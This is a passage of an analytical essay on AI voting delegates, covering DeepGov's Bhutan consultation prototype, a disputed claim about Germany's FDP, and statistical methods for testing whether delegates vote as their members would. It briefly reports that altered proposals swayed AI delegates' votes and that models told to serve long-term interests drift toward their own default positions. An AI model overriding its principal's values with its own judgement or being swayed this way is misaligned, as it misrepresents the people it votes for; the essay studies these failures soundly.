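The team's slogan for verified participation is "one citizen, one voice". At a minimum, this means that nobody can take part twice, so the software has to tie each account to something unique in the citizen's credential. If it hashes only her Telegram ID, she could open a second account with another phone number and verify it with the same wallet. A hash of her citizenship number would be the same for both accounts, so the software could reject the second one. DeepGov's README refers only to "user IDs", which could mean Telegram IDs or citizenship numbers.

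Giving each citizen one identity doesn't guarantee that their opinions count equally. Suppose 100 citizens talk to Takin about schools. Eighty of them send one message each, and 20 send 15 each to earn the credential. If the dashboard counts messages, those 20 people supply 300 of the 380, or 79%. The software could easily correct this by counting each pseudonym once per opinion. That correction relies on the same pseudonym that makes Pema traceable, because without it nobody could tell that 15 messages came from one person.

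Who takes part matters more than either of these details. Adamantine told BBS that the aim was to "listen to all the voices of all the citizens". But to be heard, a person must be a citizen, have an NDI wallet and a phone that can run it, use Telegram, and speak a language the model can process. These requirements often exclude the same people. Pema's grandmother, for example, may lack a suitable phone, a Telegram account and English.

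NDI can verify who takes part in a consultation, but it can't ensure that participants represent all 20 of Bhutan's districts, as the README claims it does. If rural people make up 60% of the population but 20% of participants, an analyst could use verified addresses to detect the gap and correct for it by giving each rural answer a weight of 3 and each urban answer a weight of 0.5. This works only if rural participants resemble the rural people who didn't take part, which is doubtful when the survey requires a smartphone. Bhutan's official happiness surveys send interviewers to people's homes, so a chatbot would need to add something, such as speed or longer answers.

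Of the prototype's features, voice messages best address these barriers, because people who can't read could still take part. But they couldn't check the transcript, so Takin would have to read its interpretation of their answers back to them and ask whether it was right. This check is especially important in languages for which speech software has had little training data.

The team advertises support for English and Dzongkha, the national language. Many Bhutanese speak another language at home, such as Tshangla in the east. BBS reported that students at a Bhutanese technology college won a competition with a plan for a model that understands and speaks such languages, so local developers evidently still see a need for one.

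Language also limits the privacy fix. Meta's list of supported languages for Llama 3.1 doesn't include Dzongkha, so a government that followed the README's example might keep the conversations private but exclude many of the people it wanted to hear from. The team suggests an internal Dzongkha model as an alternative. DHI InnoTech's *Bhutan LLM* describes plans for a national model trained on Bhutanese data, which might eventually fill that role. But the project page also describes the model as a digital extension of the country for governance and international engagement, so it would be an odd choice for interviewing Bhutanese who disagree with their government.

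Residents without citizenship have no voice under the slogan. GovInsider reported that another project at the same hackathon aimed to make it easier to check whether migrant workers comply with the rules. A migrant worker could therefore be monitored through that app and have no way to give his opinion in DeepGov's. There are good reasons to restrict a national vote to citizens, but they are weaker for a survey about clinics or housing that non-citizens also use. The team could accept their answers and report them separately.

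Finally, people may be less honest after logging in with a state identity. A chatbot may spare them some embarrassment, but Pema would still worry because she has just shown her wallet to a system whose results go to the government, and she can't verify what happens to the code.

The team could measure this with a list experiment. It would show a random half of participants four harmless statements, and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "The government ignores villages like mine". Everyone would report only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody would have to admit to agreeing with the sensitive one. If the averages were 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of people agree with it. If only 10% agree when Takin asks them directly, the other 20% are holding back. The estimate is noisy, so the test would need at least several hundred people, but without something like it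 policymakers could easily think people are content when they are being cautious.

### From Takin to sims

It's unclear whether the DeepGov team ever used the incubation support. In its slides for the Bhutan AI Residency, for which it returned in 2026, the team celebrates the prize but doesn't mention incubation or any Bhutanese agency adopting the prototype. A team promoting its work would normally mention a government client, so the government probably hadn't adopted the prototype by then.

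By that time the team had turned to Simocracy and its personal delegates. In 2025, the team described the problem as a conflict between broad participation, good information and efficiency. In the 2026 slides, it called governance "a time problem", in which the people with the best judgement can't attend the meeting. With personal delegates, one AI no longer has to settle the disagreements of an entire country, since each person can write her own constitution and send her own sim.

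But the slides on Simocracy don't mention NDI, so the team seems to have dropped the feature that set the Bhutan prototype apart from earlier online consultations. The slides still list hashed IDs and self-hosted models under privacy, although each sim is a public record.

There are some signs of the new approach in Bhutan. Besides Genesis, the Simocracy Bhutan account has published descriptions of tools for checking store licences, auditing tenders and trading shares in property. One describes a procurement system that stores a digital fingerprint of each sealed bid on a blockchain, so that an auditor can tell if anyone alters the bid later. These projects don't match the known entries from June 2025. They may come from a later Blockchain Bootcamp and Hackathon that BBS covered, but the records don't name an event.

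The records describe each project's purpose and likely public value, and link to its code. They contain no scores or reviews by sims. They could be used in an AI evaluation, but they don't show that one took place or influenced anybody's funding. The account cautiously describes Genesis as a prototype for simulation, unsuitable for a real election.

### The claim about Germany's FDP

The residency slides also make a much larger claim, that Germany's Free Democratic Party (FDP) "used it to write their party program" six months after the hackathon. The FDP, a liberal party, had lost its seats in the national parliament in February 2025. The slide cites issue 48/2025 of the news magazine *Der Spiegel* and an article about the party's general secretary headlined "Die Teilzeit-Hoffnung" ("The part-time hope"). "It" could mean the team's software or broad listening in general. The slide adds that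 broad listening went from a demonstration in Bhutan to policy input in Berlin, which suggests that the FDP got the idea from DeepGov.

The party's own documents support a weaker version of this claim. On 23 June 2025, two days before the hackathon began, the national executive resolved to write a new statement of principles and combine it with an "open, data-based and transparent" participation process (FDP, 2025). The resolution names no method or software. The party had therefore decided on the general approach before the hackathon, but it began collecting opinions only in August, so it could still have chosen its tools after seeing the Bhutan prototype.

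The FDP's later account, *Der Weg zum neuen Grundsatzprogramm* ("The path to the new statement of principles"), describes a process that looks a lot like broad listening. The party reached more than 5,500 people in August and September, members through its app and others through its website. It asked them five questions about their hopes and challenges, now and in 15 years, and about what freedom meant to them. They could answer by text or voice message. AI then analysed the answers, and the party combined them with studies of future trends to form 12 themes.

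DeepGov's prototype has text, voice and AI grouping, but Talk to the City offered most of these features before the hackathon. The account doesn't mention DeepGov or broad listening. Unless the magazine article establishes a connection, the similarity doesn't show that the party used the team's code or learned the method from the team.

"Write" is also too strong. The AI helped choose the subjects, people then submitted ideas on each one through the website or at local events, and a commission of party members was responsible for turning the material into a draft. It's hard to tell how much the public shaped even the 12 themes, because some have titles that read like campaign slogans, such as "Digitaler Turbo statt Blockade" ("Digital turbo instead of gridlock"), and the account gives no figures for how many people raised each concern.

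The programme wasn't finished when the magazine appeared, either. The national executive approved a draft, the *Berliner Thesen*, only in 2026, as the news agency dts (2026) reported in *FDP will sich von vermeintlicher Mitte lösen*. It includes proposals to protect cash in the constitution and to make it easier for cryptocurrencies to compete with official money. A party congress is due to make the final decision in June 2027.

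## Testing whether a delegate votes as its community would

Reversing the citizens' answers would have shown whether DeepGov's reviewer in Bhutan depended on those answers at all. Whether it agreed with the citizens is a separate question of fidelity, which is how closely a delegate's votes match those its principal would cast. To measure fidelity, a tester first has to decide whose votes to compare with the delegate's. A DAO offers at least five possible choices, and they can conflict even in a small vote.

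Suppose five members vote on a grant in a small DAO with a quorum of 100,000 tokens. A fund with 60,000 tokens votes For, as does Dana, with 5,000. Eli and two others, with 5,000 each, vote Against. The grant gets 65,000 tokens For and 15,000 Against, but it fails because the vote misses quorum. If Dana had spent a week reading about the grant, she would have abstained.

| Target | Result in this vote | Does an agent that votes For match it? |
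|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | Rejected | No |
| Token-weighted majority | For | Yes |
| Majority of voters | Against, 3 to 2 | No |
| Dana's vote | For | Yes |
| Dana's vote after reflection | Abstain | No |

A DAO's final voting outcome is a poor standard for testing a delegate's votes, though it's the easiest to use because DAOs publish it. The outcome mostly reflects what the largest token holders want, and a delegate that always voted with the winning side would never change a result. A personal delegate should match its member's own vote, ideally the one she would cast after reflection. A shared delegate should match the majority of the people who delegated to it, who may disagree with the rest of the DAO.

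### An agent that always votes For

If 95 of 100 proposals pass, an agent that always votes For agrees with 95% of the outcomes without reading any proposals. An agreement score means little without this base rate for comparison.

One remedy is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected if the agent kept its overall share of For votes but cast them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Another remedy is to report accuracy separately for rejected proposals. Compare the agent that always votes For with one that reads the proposals and makes some mistakes:

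| | Always votes For | Reads the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees on passed proposals | 95 of 95 | 91 of 95 |
| Agrees on rejected proposals | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Overall agreement | 95% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.47 |

The second agent is clearly better despite its lower overall score. But with only five rejections, a single vote changes its accuracy on them by 20 percentage points, so a real test needs many more rejections.

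The example is close to how DAOs vote. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) cites acceptance rates of about 75 to 90% on three early platforms. On Compound, proposals got an average of 88.6% of votes in favour, with a median of 97.7%. One reason is that proposers tend to test ideas on a forum and drop the unpopular ones before a formal vote.

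Balietti and colleagues studied 127,281 proposals on Snapshot, the main website for DAO votes held off the blockchain. The first option on the ballot received 70% of the voting power on average. An option that the proposal's author had voted for received a share 58.8 points higher than an otherwise similar option. Some of that advantage came from the author's own tokens, but about two thirds of it remained when the researchers removed those tokens from proposals where other people had also voted. These are correlations, and authors may simply propose what members already want. Even so, they suggest comparing any AI delegate with two simple rules, one that always picks the first option and one that copies the author's vote.

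### DAO-AI and its 92.5%

DAO-AI, a recommender by Capponi and colleagues, has had the largest test of any AI voter on DAO proposals. They collected 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap, Lido and Arbitrum, and ran the system with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The system had four tools. One fetched proposals and votes from Snapshot, one rated forum comments as positive or negative, one tracked which option led at each stage of voting, and one compared token prices and deposits from three days before a vote to three days after.

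The evaluation uses three shares for each proposal *p*. If voter *i* has *wᵢ* tokens, they are

$$S_p = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, \mathbf{1}\{\text{vote}_i = \text{outcome}\}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad A_p = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, \mathbf{1}\{\text{vote}_i = \text{AI}\}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad H_p = \frac{\text{voters who agree with the AI}}{\text{all voters}}$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. *S* is the share of voting power behind the outcome, *A* is the share of voting power that agreed with the agent, and *H* is the share of voters who agreed with it. In the five-member vote, an agent that chose For would have *A* = 65/80, or 81%, and *H* = 2/5, or 40%. If the rejection counts as a win for Against, *S* would be 19%.

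| | All proposals | Contested proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of proposals | 3,382 | 156 |
| Agent chose the final outcome | 92.5% | 54.2% |
| Average *A* (tokens that agreed with the agent) | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Average *H* (voters who agreed with the agent) | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Average *S* (tokens behind the outcome) | 0.94 | 0.37 |

A proposal counts as contested if at most 60% of the voting power supported the outcome. The agent matched the outcome on 58% of the 118 contested proposals with two main options. With so few proposals, the margin of error is about nine points, so the agent may have done no better than chance.

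The contested outcomes may also be a poor measure of what voters wanted. On average, the agent's choices had more voting power behind them than the recorded outcomes did (0.45 against 0.37), which is possible only if the recorded outcome sometimes wasn't the option with the most tokens. Missed quorums, as in the five-member vote, or errors in the data could explain this. Either way, the agent seems to have matched voters' preferences somewhat better than the 54.2% suggests.

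Capponi and colleagues don't report how many of the proposals passed, so we can't tell how well an agent that always voted For would have done. The closest figures they give are for two-option proposals, where DAO-AI matched the outcome of 99.1% of the 2,553 labelled "change = yes" and 63.7% of the 398 labelled "change = no". According to a note, the label describes what the proposal asks for. If it instead records whether the proposal passed, an agent that always voted For would have matched 87% of these outcomes, against DAO-AI's 94%, and kappa would be about 0.72, which is good. If the note is right, the published figures aren't enough to calculate kappa.

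The agent could see votes already cast on the proposal it was deciding. Its instructions were to use "vote progress only as a data point", and they refer to the option currently ahead. Some of the voting tool's measures, such as the share of late votes that went to the winner, can't be calculated until the vote is over. This leak seems to have mattered little, because the agent still matched 91.7% of the outcomes in a second run without tallies or ongoing discussion. Its choices in the two runs differed on only 134 proposals. A high base rate could therefore explain far more of the agreement than the tallies do. Neither run rules out that GPT-4o mini may also have been trained on text about some of the older votes.

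DAO-AI also agreed with outcomes more often than the average human voter, who did so 76.6% of the time. This comparison is odd, because a member who votes Against a popular proposal is giving her opinion, so her disagreement with the outcome isn't an error. An agent that always voted For might well have beaten the average member too. The gap also nearly disappears when measured by average token-weighted alignment, on which the agent scored 0.912 and humans 0.908.

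The market results add little. Across most types of proposal, the token's price rose after 46 to 52% of the decisions the agent endorsed and 46 to 48% of those the DAOs adopted. The agent and the DAOs made the same choice more than nine times out of ten, so the figures could hardly have differed much.

Because DAO-AI aims for long-term growth, its results can't show whether an agent would apply a community's values. Xia and colleagues describe the results as a sign that language models can already approximate the median voter. A safer reading is that a general model with a growth goal usually agrees with proposals that DAOs were likely to pass anyway. The researchers list the coverage of public data and the use of one main model as limitations, but they should also have listed the missing base rate.

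### Copying a proxy adviser

Copying a single organisation with clear principles is easier for an agent than representing a community. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, by the Stanford political scientist Andy Hall, describes a test using ISS, one of the two dominant firms advising investment funds on shareholder votes. Hall wrote ISS's principles into the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4 and gave it 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right prompt, it agreed with ISS on over 90% of them.

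On 35 proposals, that means at least 32 matches, and with exactly 32 the true rate could plausibly be between about 77% and 98%. Hall also seems to have refined the prompt using the same proposals he scored it on, which tends to inflate the result. He doesn't report how often ISS recommended a vote in favour, so the base rate is missing here too.

Hall's more useful finding is that agreement shifted noticeably when he emphasised "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability". (He also got his agents to change their votes by altering the proposals, which is a problem of manipulation.) In a DAO, whoever turns survey results into an agent constitution can change votes through a choice of phrase that most members wouldn't notice. A test of fidelity should therefore include a few rewordings of the constitution that its authors consider equivalent, because votes that change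 between these versions aren't determined by the members' values.

Hall's students at Stanford had less success with their own agents. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a class in which thirty students voted on ten shareholder proposals without knowing that their votes would later be used to test the agents. A week later, each student explained her views to an agent in whatever way she liked. The agents then matched their students' votes 62% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing.

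Two agents matched all ten of their students' votes. One student had asked her agent for the ten questions it expected her to find hardest, and another had told his to argue with him. Two perfect scores would be extremely unlikely if the agents were flipping coins, as Hall points out, but if every agent had a 62% chance on each vote, at least two of thirty would get a perfect score about 3% of the time. That's still unusual, so the two methods are worth testing again, ideally with more than ten votes per student. It would also help to know how often the students agreed with one another. If 70% of them typically voted the same way, a single agent that voted with the majority would have beaten the personal ones.

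### How well models predict one person

Earlier research made personal delegates look more promising. The 2024 Brazilian study compared language models with a simple rule that left-wing volunteers prefer Lula's policies and right-wing volunteers prefer Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons, Gudiño-Rosero reports. When left-wing volunteers chose policies from Lula's programme, every model predicted at least 80% of the choices, while the rule predicted 71%. The models could also predict choices between two policies from the same candidate, which the rule cannot do.

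The other influential study of that year, by Park and colleagues, built agents of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that these agents reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, with 85% accuracy. The figure is normalised because people don't always repeat their own answers. If someone repeats 80% of her answers two weeks later and her agent matches 68% of her answers, the agent's normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. Agents given only people's demographic traits reached about 70%.

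A larger test, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), gave much weaker results. The researchers recruited people who had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They gave each person's answers to a language model to create a digital twin, then put new questions to both. The 19 studies measured 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods.

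They scored each twin's accuracy by how close its answer was to the person's. If Dana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 0.83. They also measured correlation across people, which shows whether the twins of people who give higher answers also give higher answers.

| What the model knew | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
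|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic traits only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a model given no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. The 500 answers helped the twins tell people apart, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.20. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model without personal information than to those of the people they imitated. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't solve the problem. The best correlation Peng and colleagues got from any set-up was 0.232.

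It is hard to say why Park and colleagues did so much better. Interviews may contain more useful information than questionnaires. But Peng and colleagues note that the interview study's data aren't public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. They add that the models may have seen well-known surveys and experiments in training.

Basic statistical methods can predict people's survey answers as well as a language model can. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four language models with a table that predicts a person's answer from their demographic group. On the General Social Survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and no model did better. A logistic regression, a standard formula fitted to other people's answers, reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, every model was much less accurate than the table.

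This is difficult partly because people with the same traits can want very different things. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the example of two white women aged 67, one of whom eats 800 kilocalories a day and the other 2,200. A model given only their age, race and sex can't tell them apart, though it may estimate the group's average well. An accurate average could be enough for a delegate shared by the community, but a personal delegate has to predict what one particular person wants.

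DAO members often use pseudonyms, so their delegates may have no demographic information and will need to learn from what members write and how they vote. Past choices may be a better guide than what members write. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found in experiments that about three quarters of participants conveyed their preferences to an AI agent at least as well through their choices as through written instructions.

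A delegate could also use past choices very simply, by assuming that a member will vote on a new proposal as she did on the most similar old one. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested methods of this kind on two surveys about automated vehicles, using software that measures how similar two questions are in meaning. Language models generally did better, but on one survey the simple methods matched them when the models had only about 20% of the human answers to work from. Most DAO members' delegates would also have only a short record to work from.

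### Accurate on average, wrong about a group

Errors matter more when they fall on the same people. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had two models predict how thousands of real Americans voted in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The models got each voter's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. For each group *r*, the researchers compared the share of Democratic votes that the model predicted with the share that the group reported:

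$$\varepsilon_r = |\hat{\theta}_r - \theta_r|, \qquad \varepsilon_{\max} = \max_r \varepsilon_r$$

The second quantity is the worst-group error. For 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 each predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, and their overall Democratic shares were off by only 3.1 and 1.4 points. Yet both models overestimated the Democratic share among Native Americans by almost 14 points. That estimate is rough because the group had only 89 people, but the errors for men are more reliable. In all three elections, Claude underestimated the Democratic share among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points and overestimated it among women, making its predicted gender gap about three times the real one.

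These errors can cancel out in the total, so overall accuracy can hide them. Asking the model several times doesn't help, because Claude gave the same answer in all five attempts for over 99% of voters. Qi and colleagues also tried telling the models not to under-represent the preferences of a voter's racial or ethnic community. For Native Americans in 2020, this raised Claude's error from 12.4 to 25.8 points, apparently because the instruction made it rely more on stereotypes.

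Withholding information about voters sometimes reduced Claude's errors. Leaving out voters' gender cut its largest error for a gender group by 42%, and leaving out education cut its largest error for an education group by 64%. But leaving out race raised the average error for racial groups by over 40%. There's no general rule about which traits to hide, so a DAO would have to test each one.

Other studies find different groups at a disadvantage. The digital twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), models predicted centre-left and progressive members best and those at the political edges worst. If this pattern holds in DAOs, AI delegates would represent members with mainstream views better than those with unusual views.

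Vote prediction in the European Parliament also shows how baselines put a score in context. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Mistral Large correctly predicted 75.4% of members' votes when it wasn't given their gender. Guessing got 50.2% right, and a rule that used each political group's most common past vote got 65.3%. Using the group's vote on the same question got 88.3%. The model's predictions therefore reflected more than party habits, but were less accurate than predictions based on how a member's colleagues had voted on that question.

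### The vote after reflection

This target is the hardest to test because there is no record of how Dana would have voted after a week of reading. One way to test it is to compare agents with people who did deliberate. In 2017, South Korea convened a panel of citizens to discuss whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes 498 agents per model, built from the panel's first survey, that read summaries of the arguments and debated for three rounds.

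Among real panel members who took a side, 57% wanted to resume construction at the start and 59% at the end. Between 29% and 89% of the agents wanted to resume at the start, depending on the model. After debating, the agents of every model leaned towards halting construction, with 31 to 49% in favour of resuming. Debating didn't consistently bring the agents closer to the real panel than reasoning individually did. This is one poll on one subject, but it's a reason not to treat an agent's vote after deliberation as a forecast of its member's vote.

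A model told to serve someone's long-term interests may fall back on its own opinions. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares two instructions, one to predict how a person would vote now and one to choose what serves her long-term interests. On disputed subjects, the long-term instruction moved votes towards the model's default position. DAO-AI has a similar instruction to pursue long-term growth, though for an organisation rather than a person. Before a DAO relies on such an instruction, it should check how often its agent's votes match the answers the same model gives without any constitution.

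### A test that a DAO could run

A DAO's own record contains too few contested votes for a good test. In the DAO-AI data, about 5% of proposals were contested. At that rate, a DAO would need around 1,300 proposals to get 60 contested ones, and if an agent matched 70% of those, the margin of error would still be almost 12 points. The DAO can use its past votes for a first check, but then it has to ask its members.

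The first check should use held-out votes, meaning votes that nobody used to build or adjust the agent. Ideally these are more recent than the language model's training data. The testers would fix the agent's instructions, give it each proposal and the forum discussion from before the ballot opened, and hide the tallies and the proposal author's vote. They would report kappa and accuracy on rejected proposals, and compare the agent with three baselines: always voting For, copying the proposal author's vote, and using the same language model without the community's constitution. If the agent can't beat the model without the constitution, the constitution isn't helping it predict the community's votes.

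For the second part, the DAO would draw a random sample of the members who delegated to the agent and ask each to vote on perhaps ten proposals from a set of about 40. The set would contain proposals likely to divide them, such as close votes from other DAOs, withdrawn drafts, and a few invented cases. Members would vote before learning how the agent voted, because some would otherwise go along with it. Some would answer the same questions again two weeks later, since an agent can't be expected to match a member more reliably than she matches herself. Others would get a briefing and time for discussion before voting, and their answers would serve as the considered votes.

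Asking members how satisfied they are is easier, but it doesn't measure whether a delegate votes as they would. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people helped divide a budget for AI safety in three ways: by joining a discussion with AI agents, by sending an agent to speak for them, or by giving their views to a single AI. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single AI and joining the discussion themselves, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But people can be satisfied with an agent that misrepresents them, especially if they never check. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, participants who preferred the agent with written instructions believed on average that it matched them better, but the agent that had learned from their choices actually did.

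To find out how much influence each participant had on a group's budget, Anthis and colleagues used a similarity score that is also useful for testing agents that divide money. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between two budgets, in percentage points. Suppose Dana would split a fund 50, 30, 20 and 0 among four projects and her agent proposes 40, 30, 20 and 10. The differences add up to 20, so the similarity is 90. An even split would score 70, so this measure also needs a baseline.

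Finally, the DAO should report the results for each opinion group, using groups from an earlier survey so that the test answers don't define them. Suppose the members fall into a group of 40 and a group of 10, and a shared delegate votes on 40 contested proposals. It matches the larger group's majority on 34 of them (85%) and the smaller group's on 22 (55%). Most of the smaller group's matches come from the 24 proposals on which the two majorities agree, where the delegate matches both 20 times. On the other 16, it sides with the larger group 14 times and the smaller group twice. A better prediction model would do little to change this, because one vote can't match both groups when they disagree. The DAO would have to decide how often the smaller group should get its way.

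## When an AI's vote represents people

A delegate could match its members' votes almost perfectly and still not represent them, because accuracy is only part of what people mean by representation. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished the parts in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), and later writers mostly start from her distinctions. The table applies these distinctions to Dana and her agent, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*.

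| Sense of representation | The agent represents Dana if | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | it is like her in the ways that matter | Compare its votes with hers |
| Authorisation | she gave it the power to act for her | Look up her delegation on the blockchain |
| Accountability | she can demand reasons and dismiss it | See whether she can stop it in time |
| Acting in her interest | its votes are good for her | Follow what the proposals did |
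| Acceptance | she regards it as standing for her | Ask her |

Fidelity tests cover the first row, and satisfaction surveys cover the last. An agent can do well on both even if Dana never agreed to it.

Accountability is hard to apply to software. Fear of being voted out is supposed to keep a politician responsive, but an agent has no career to lose. Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, describes an alternative in which people choose a representative who already shares their aims, then mostly expect her to explain herself. A member can do roughly this with software by testing several agents, picking one and reading its reasons. But Mansbridge assumes a representative has her own motives for doing what voters want, while an agent's aims depend partly on instructions that somebody can edit. If Dana picks a good agent in January, she still has to check in June that the operator hasn't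 changed its model or instructions.

### Instructions or judgement

In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgement, and betrays them if he gives it up for their opinion. Political theorists call such a representative a trustee, and one who follows the voters' expressed wishes a delegate. DAOs use "delegate" more broadly, for both kinds. Pitkin thought each view was partly right. A representative has to act independently, but the people she represents must in some sense act through her, so she can't be in lasting conflict with them.

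Andrew Rehfeld divides the choice into three parts: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement she relies on, and how far she responds to the threat of dismissal. The division is useful for AI delegates because designers can set each part separately. DAO-AI is a trustee in all three respects, since it aims at the organisation's growth, relies on the model's judgement and has no way to respond to Dana. An agent that votes as Dana would after a week of study aims at her good but relies heavily on its own judgement.

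Burke's argument is weaker for software than for people. Bristol's voters could assess his character and listen to his speeches before they chose him. *From Delegates to Trustees* found that a model's judgement tends to drift towards a default position, which Dana didn't choose. A sensible compromise is for the agent to follow her on values and use its own judgement on facts. It may vote Against because it discovered that the applicants could pay themselves, but not because it thinks she should care more about growth. It should ask her about questions that mix the two, such as whether a quarter of the budget is too much for administration.

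### Four premises

Lavi makes the case for AI delegates for whole countries. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* suggests that AI systems able to work out people's views and argue for them might appear first outside government. For a DAO, the argument runs as follows:

1. Members don't have time to judge most proposals.
2. When they delegate to other people, a few of those people end up with most of the power.
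3. Software can learn a member's values well enough to vote on them.
4. A vote that follows from those values counts as the member's own.

If all four are true, a DAO can treat an AI delegate's votes as its members' votes.

Lack of time may not be the main reason people stay away. In the ninth round of Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, 48.7% of respondents said that one of the main things keeping them out of community decisions was the belief that their view won't change anything. Dana could reasonably feel the same. Her 5,000 tokens are 0.0035% of the quorum for a spending proposal at Arbitrum, and an agent doesn't give her any more. With so little chance of affecting the result, she won't read for two hours before voting, but she might spend a minute. That is a good reason to make voting quick, though tools other than delegates could also help. In the same survey, 77.2%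 said they would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a personal report on how a decision would affect their household, and a summariser could do that.

There is good evidence that power in DAOs is concentrated, but replacing human delegates with software might only move that power. Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* argues that under Hidalgo's version of this proposal, the experts who design the algorithms would become the kingmakers. Voting would probably be the only legitimate way to authorise their power, so one form of representation would replace another. The companies that provide the models could gain power in the same way. People who already control many votes can also use AI without giving any up. According to *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, JPMorgan is reportedly replacing human proxy advisers with an AI system to vote $7 trillion of client assets.

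Defenders of AI delegates can answer that a human delegate votes the same way for everyone who chose her, while software can vote differently for each member. I think this argument holds for personal delegates if members can choose from several operators. It doesn't support putting one shared delegate at the top of every member's list.

The third premise also faces a more basic objection than error rates. Many theorists of representation, most prominently Michael Saward, hold that people's interests and preferences aren't fully formed until a representative puts them into words. Dana probably has no view on the formula for Arbitrum's quorum, so her answer, like that of the parent asked about a social media ban, will depend on how her agent puts the question. On such questions there is no existing opinion for the agent to learn, and it partly creates the one it reports.

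But human delegates do this too, and "well enough" depends on the alternative. Suppose Dana would otherwise not vote, and each proposal has two options that matter equally to her. An agent that matches her with probability *c* is then worth, per ballot,

$$c - (1 - c) = 2c - 1$$

votes in her direction. At 62%, the average in the Stanford class, 100 ballots bring her 62 votes for her side and 38 against it, a net gain of 24. At 45% she loses 10 and would do better with no agent at all. So an agent with good average accuracy can still harm members whose views it persistently gets wrong. And if Dana already votes, the agent has to beat her own hurried reading, which is a much higher bar.

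That leaves the premise that the vote counts as hers. Learning her values can't establish this alone, as three cases show.

### A perfect prediction that nobody authorised

Suppose researchers train a model on Dana's public votes and forum posts, and it predicts her next 100 votes correctly. To raise turnout, the DAO starts casting the predicted votes for her and every other member who doesn't vote.

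The model resembles her perfectly and may well serve her interests, but the votes it casts aren't hers. A bank that correctly predicts her next donation still can't make the transfer without her permission. She also loses the option of not voting. At Arbitrum, members who dislike a proposal can withhold their votes and hope that it misses quorum, but a predicted For or Abstain vote would count towards that quorum.

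The prediction is still useful as evidence. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) examines how votes on projects change when AI stands in for some abstainers. Alternatives to simple majority voting did better at keeping winning projects that would have lost without the AI's votes, and errors in the AI's estimates changed their results less. A DAO could publish such a simulation next to the real tally, without counting the simulated votes, so members can see whom low turnout hurts.

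Unauthorised agents can gain influence even without a vote. The philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that someone becomes an informal representative when an audience treats her as speaking for a group, whether or not the group chose her. If Bhutanese officials had treated the reviews by DeepGov's prototype as the citizens' opinion, the prototype would have become an informal representative of people who had never heard of it.

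### A member who has changed her mind

In January Dana authorises an agent and tells it that she is wary of administrative costs. By May, after a week on the forum, she is convinced that security reviews are worth paying for, but she forgets to tell the agent. In June the agent votes Against a grant because of its administrative costs.

The DAO should count the vote because other members need to rely on the result, and someone who posts a ballot and then changes her mind has still voted. Whether the agent represented Dana depends on whether she had a realistic chance to stop it. Pitkin's standard is that a representative must act in the principal's interest and in a way the principal doesn't object to, and that the principal's wishes must remain potentially relevant. If Dana got a clear message a week before the vote and ignored it, the agent arguably met that standard, but if she got no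 message, her silence wasn't agreement.

This case is probably the most common of the three. On Habermolt, agents join debates for their users. Low and colleagues note that users needn't be aware of most of these debates, and 82% of the agents' opinions were never revised. Instructions also become less reliable over time. If 2% of members change their minds about a given value each month, and none change back, about 11% of the instructions on it are out of date after six months and 22% after a year.

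### A compromise that no group would choose

A shared delegate holds 20 million tokens. Members with 16 million of them want to vote For the grant, and members with the other 4 million want to vote Against. The delegate looks for a middle position and abstains, which neither group asked for. Under Arbitrum's rules, abstentions count toward quorum, so abstaining can help the grant pass.

| What the agent does | For | Against | Counts towards quorum |
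|---|---|---|---|
| Votes with the majority | 20 million | 0 | 20 million |
| Abstains | 0 | 0 | 20 million |
| Splits its votes | 16 million | 4 million | 16 million |
| Doesn't vote | 0 | 0 | 0 |

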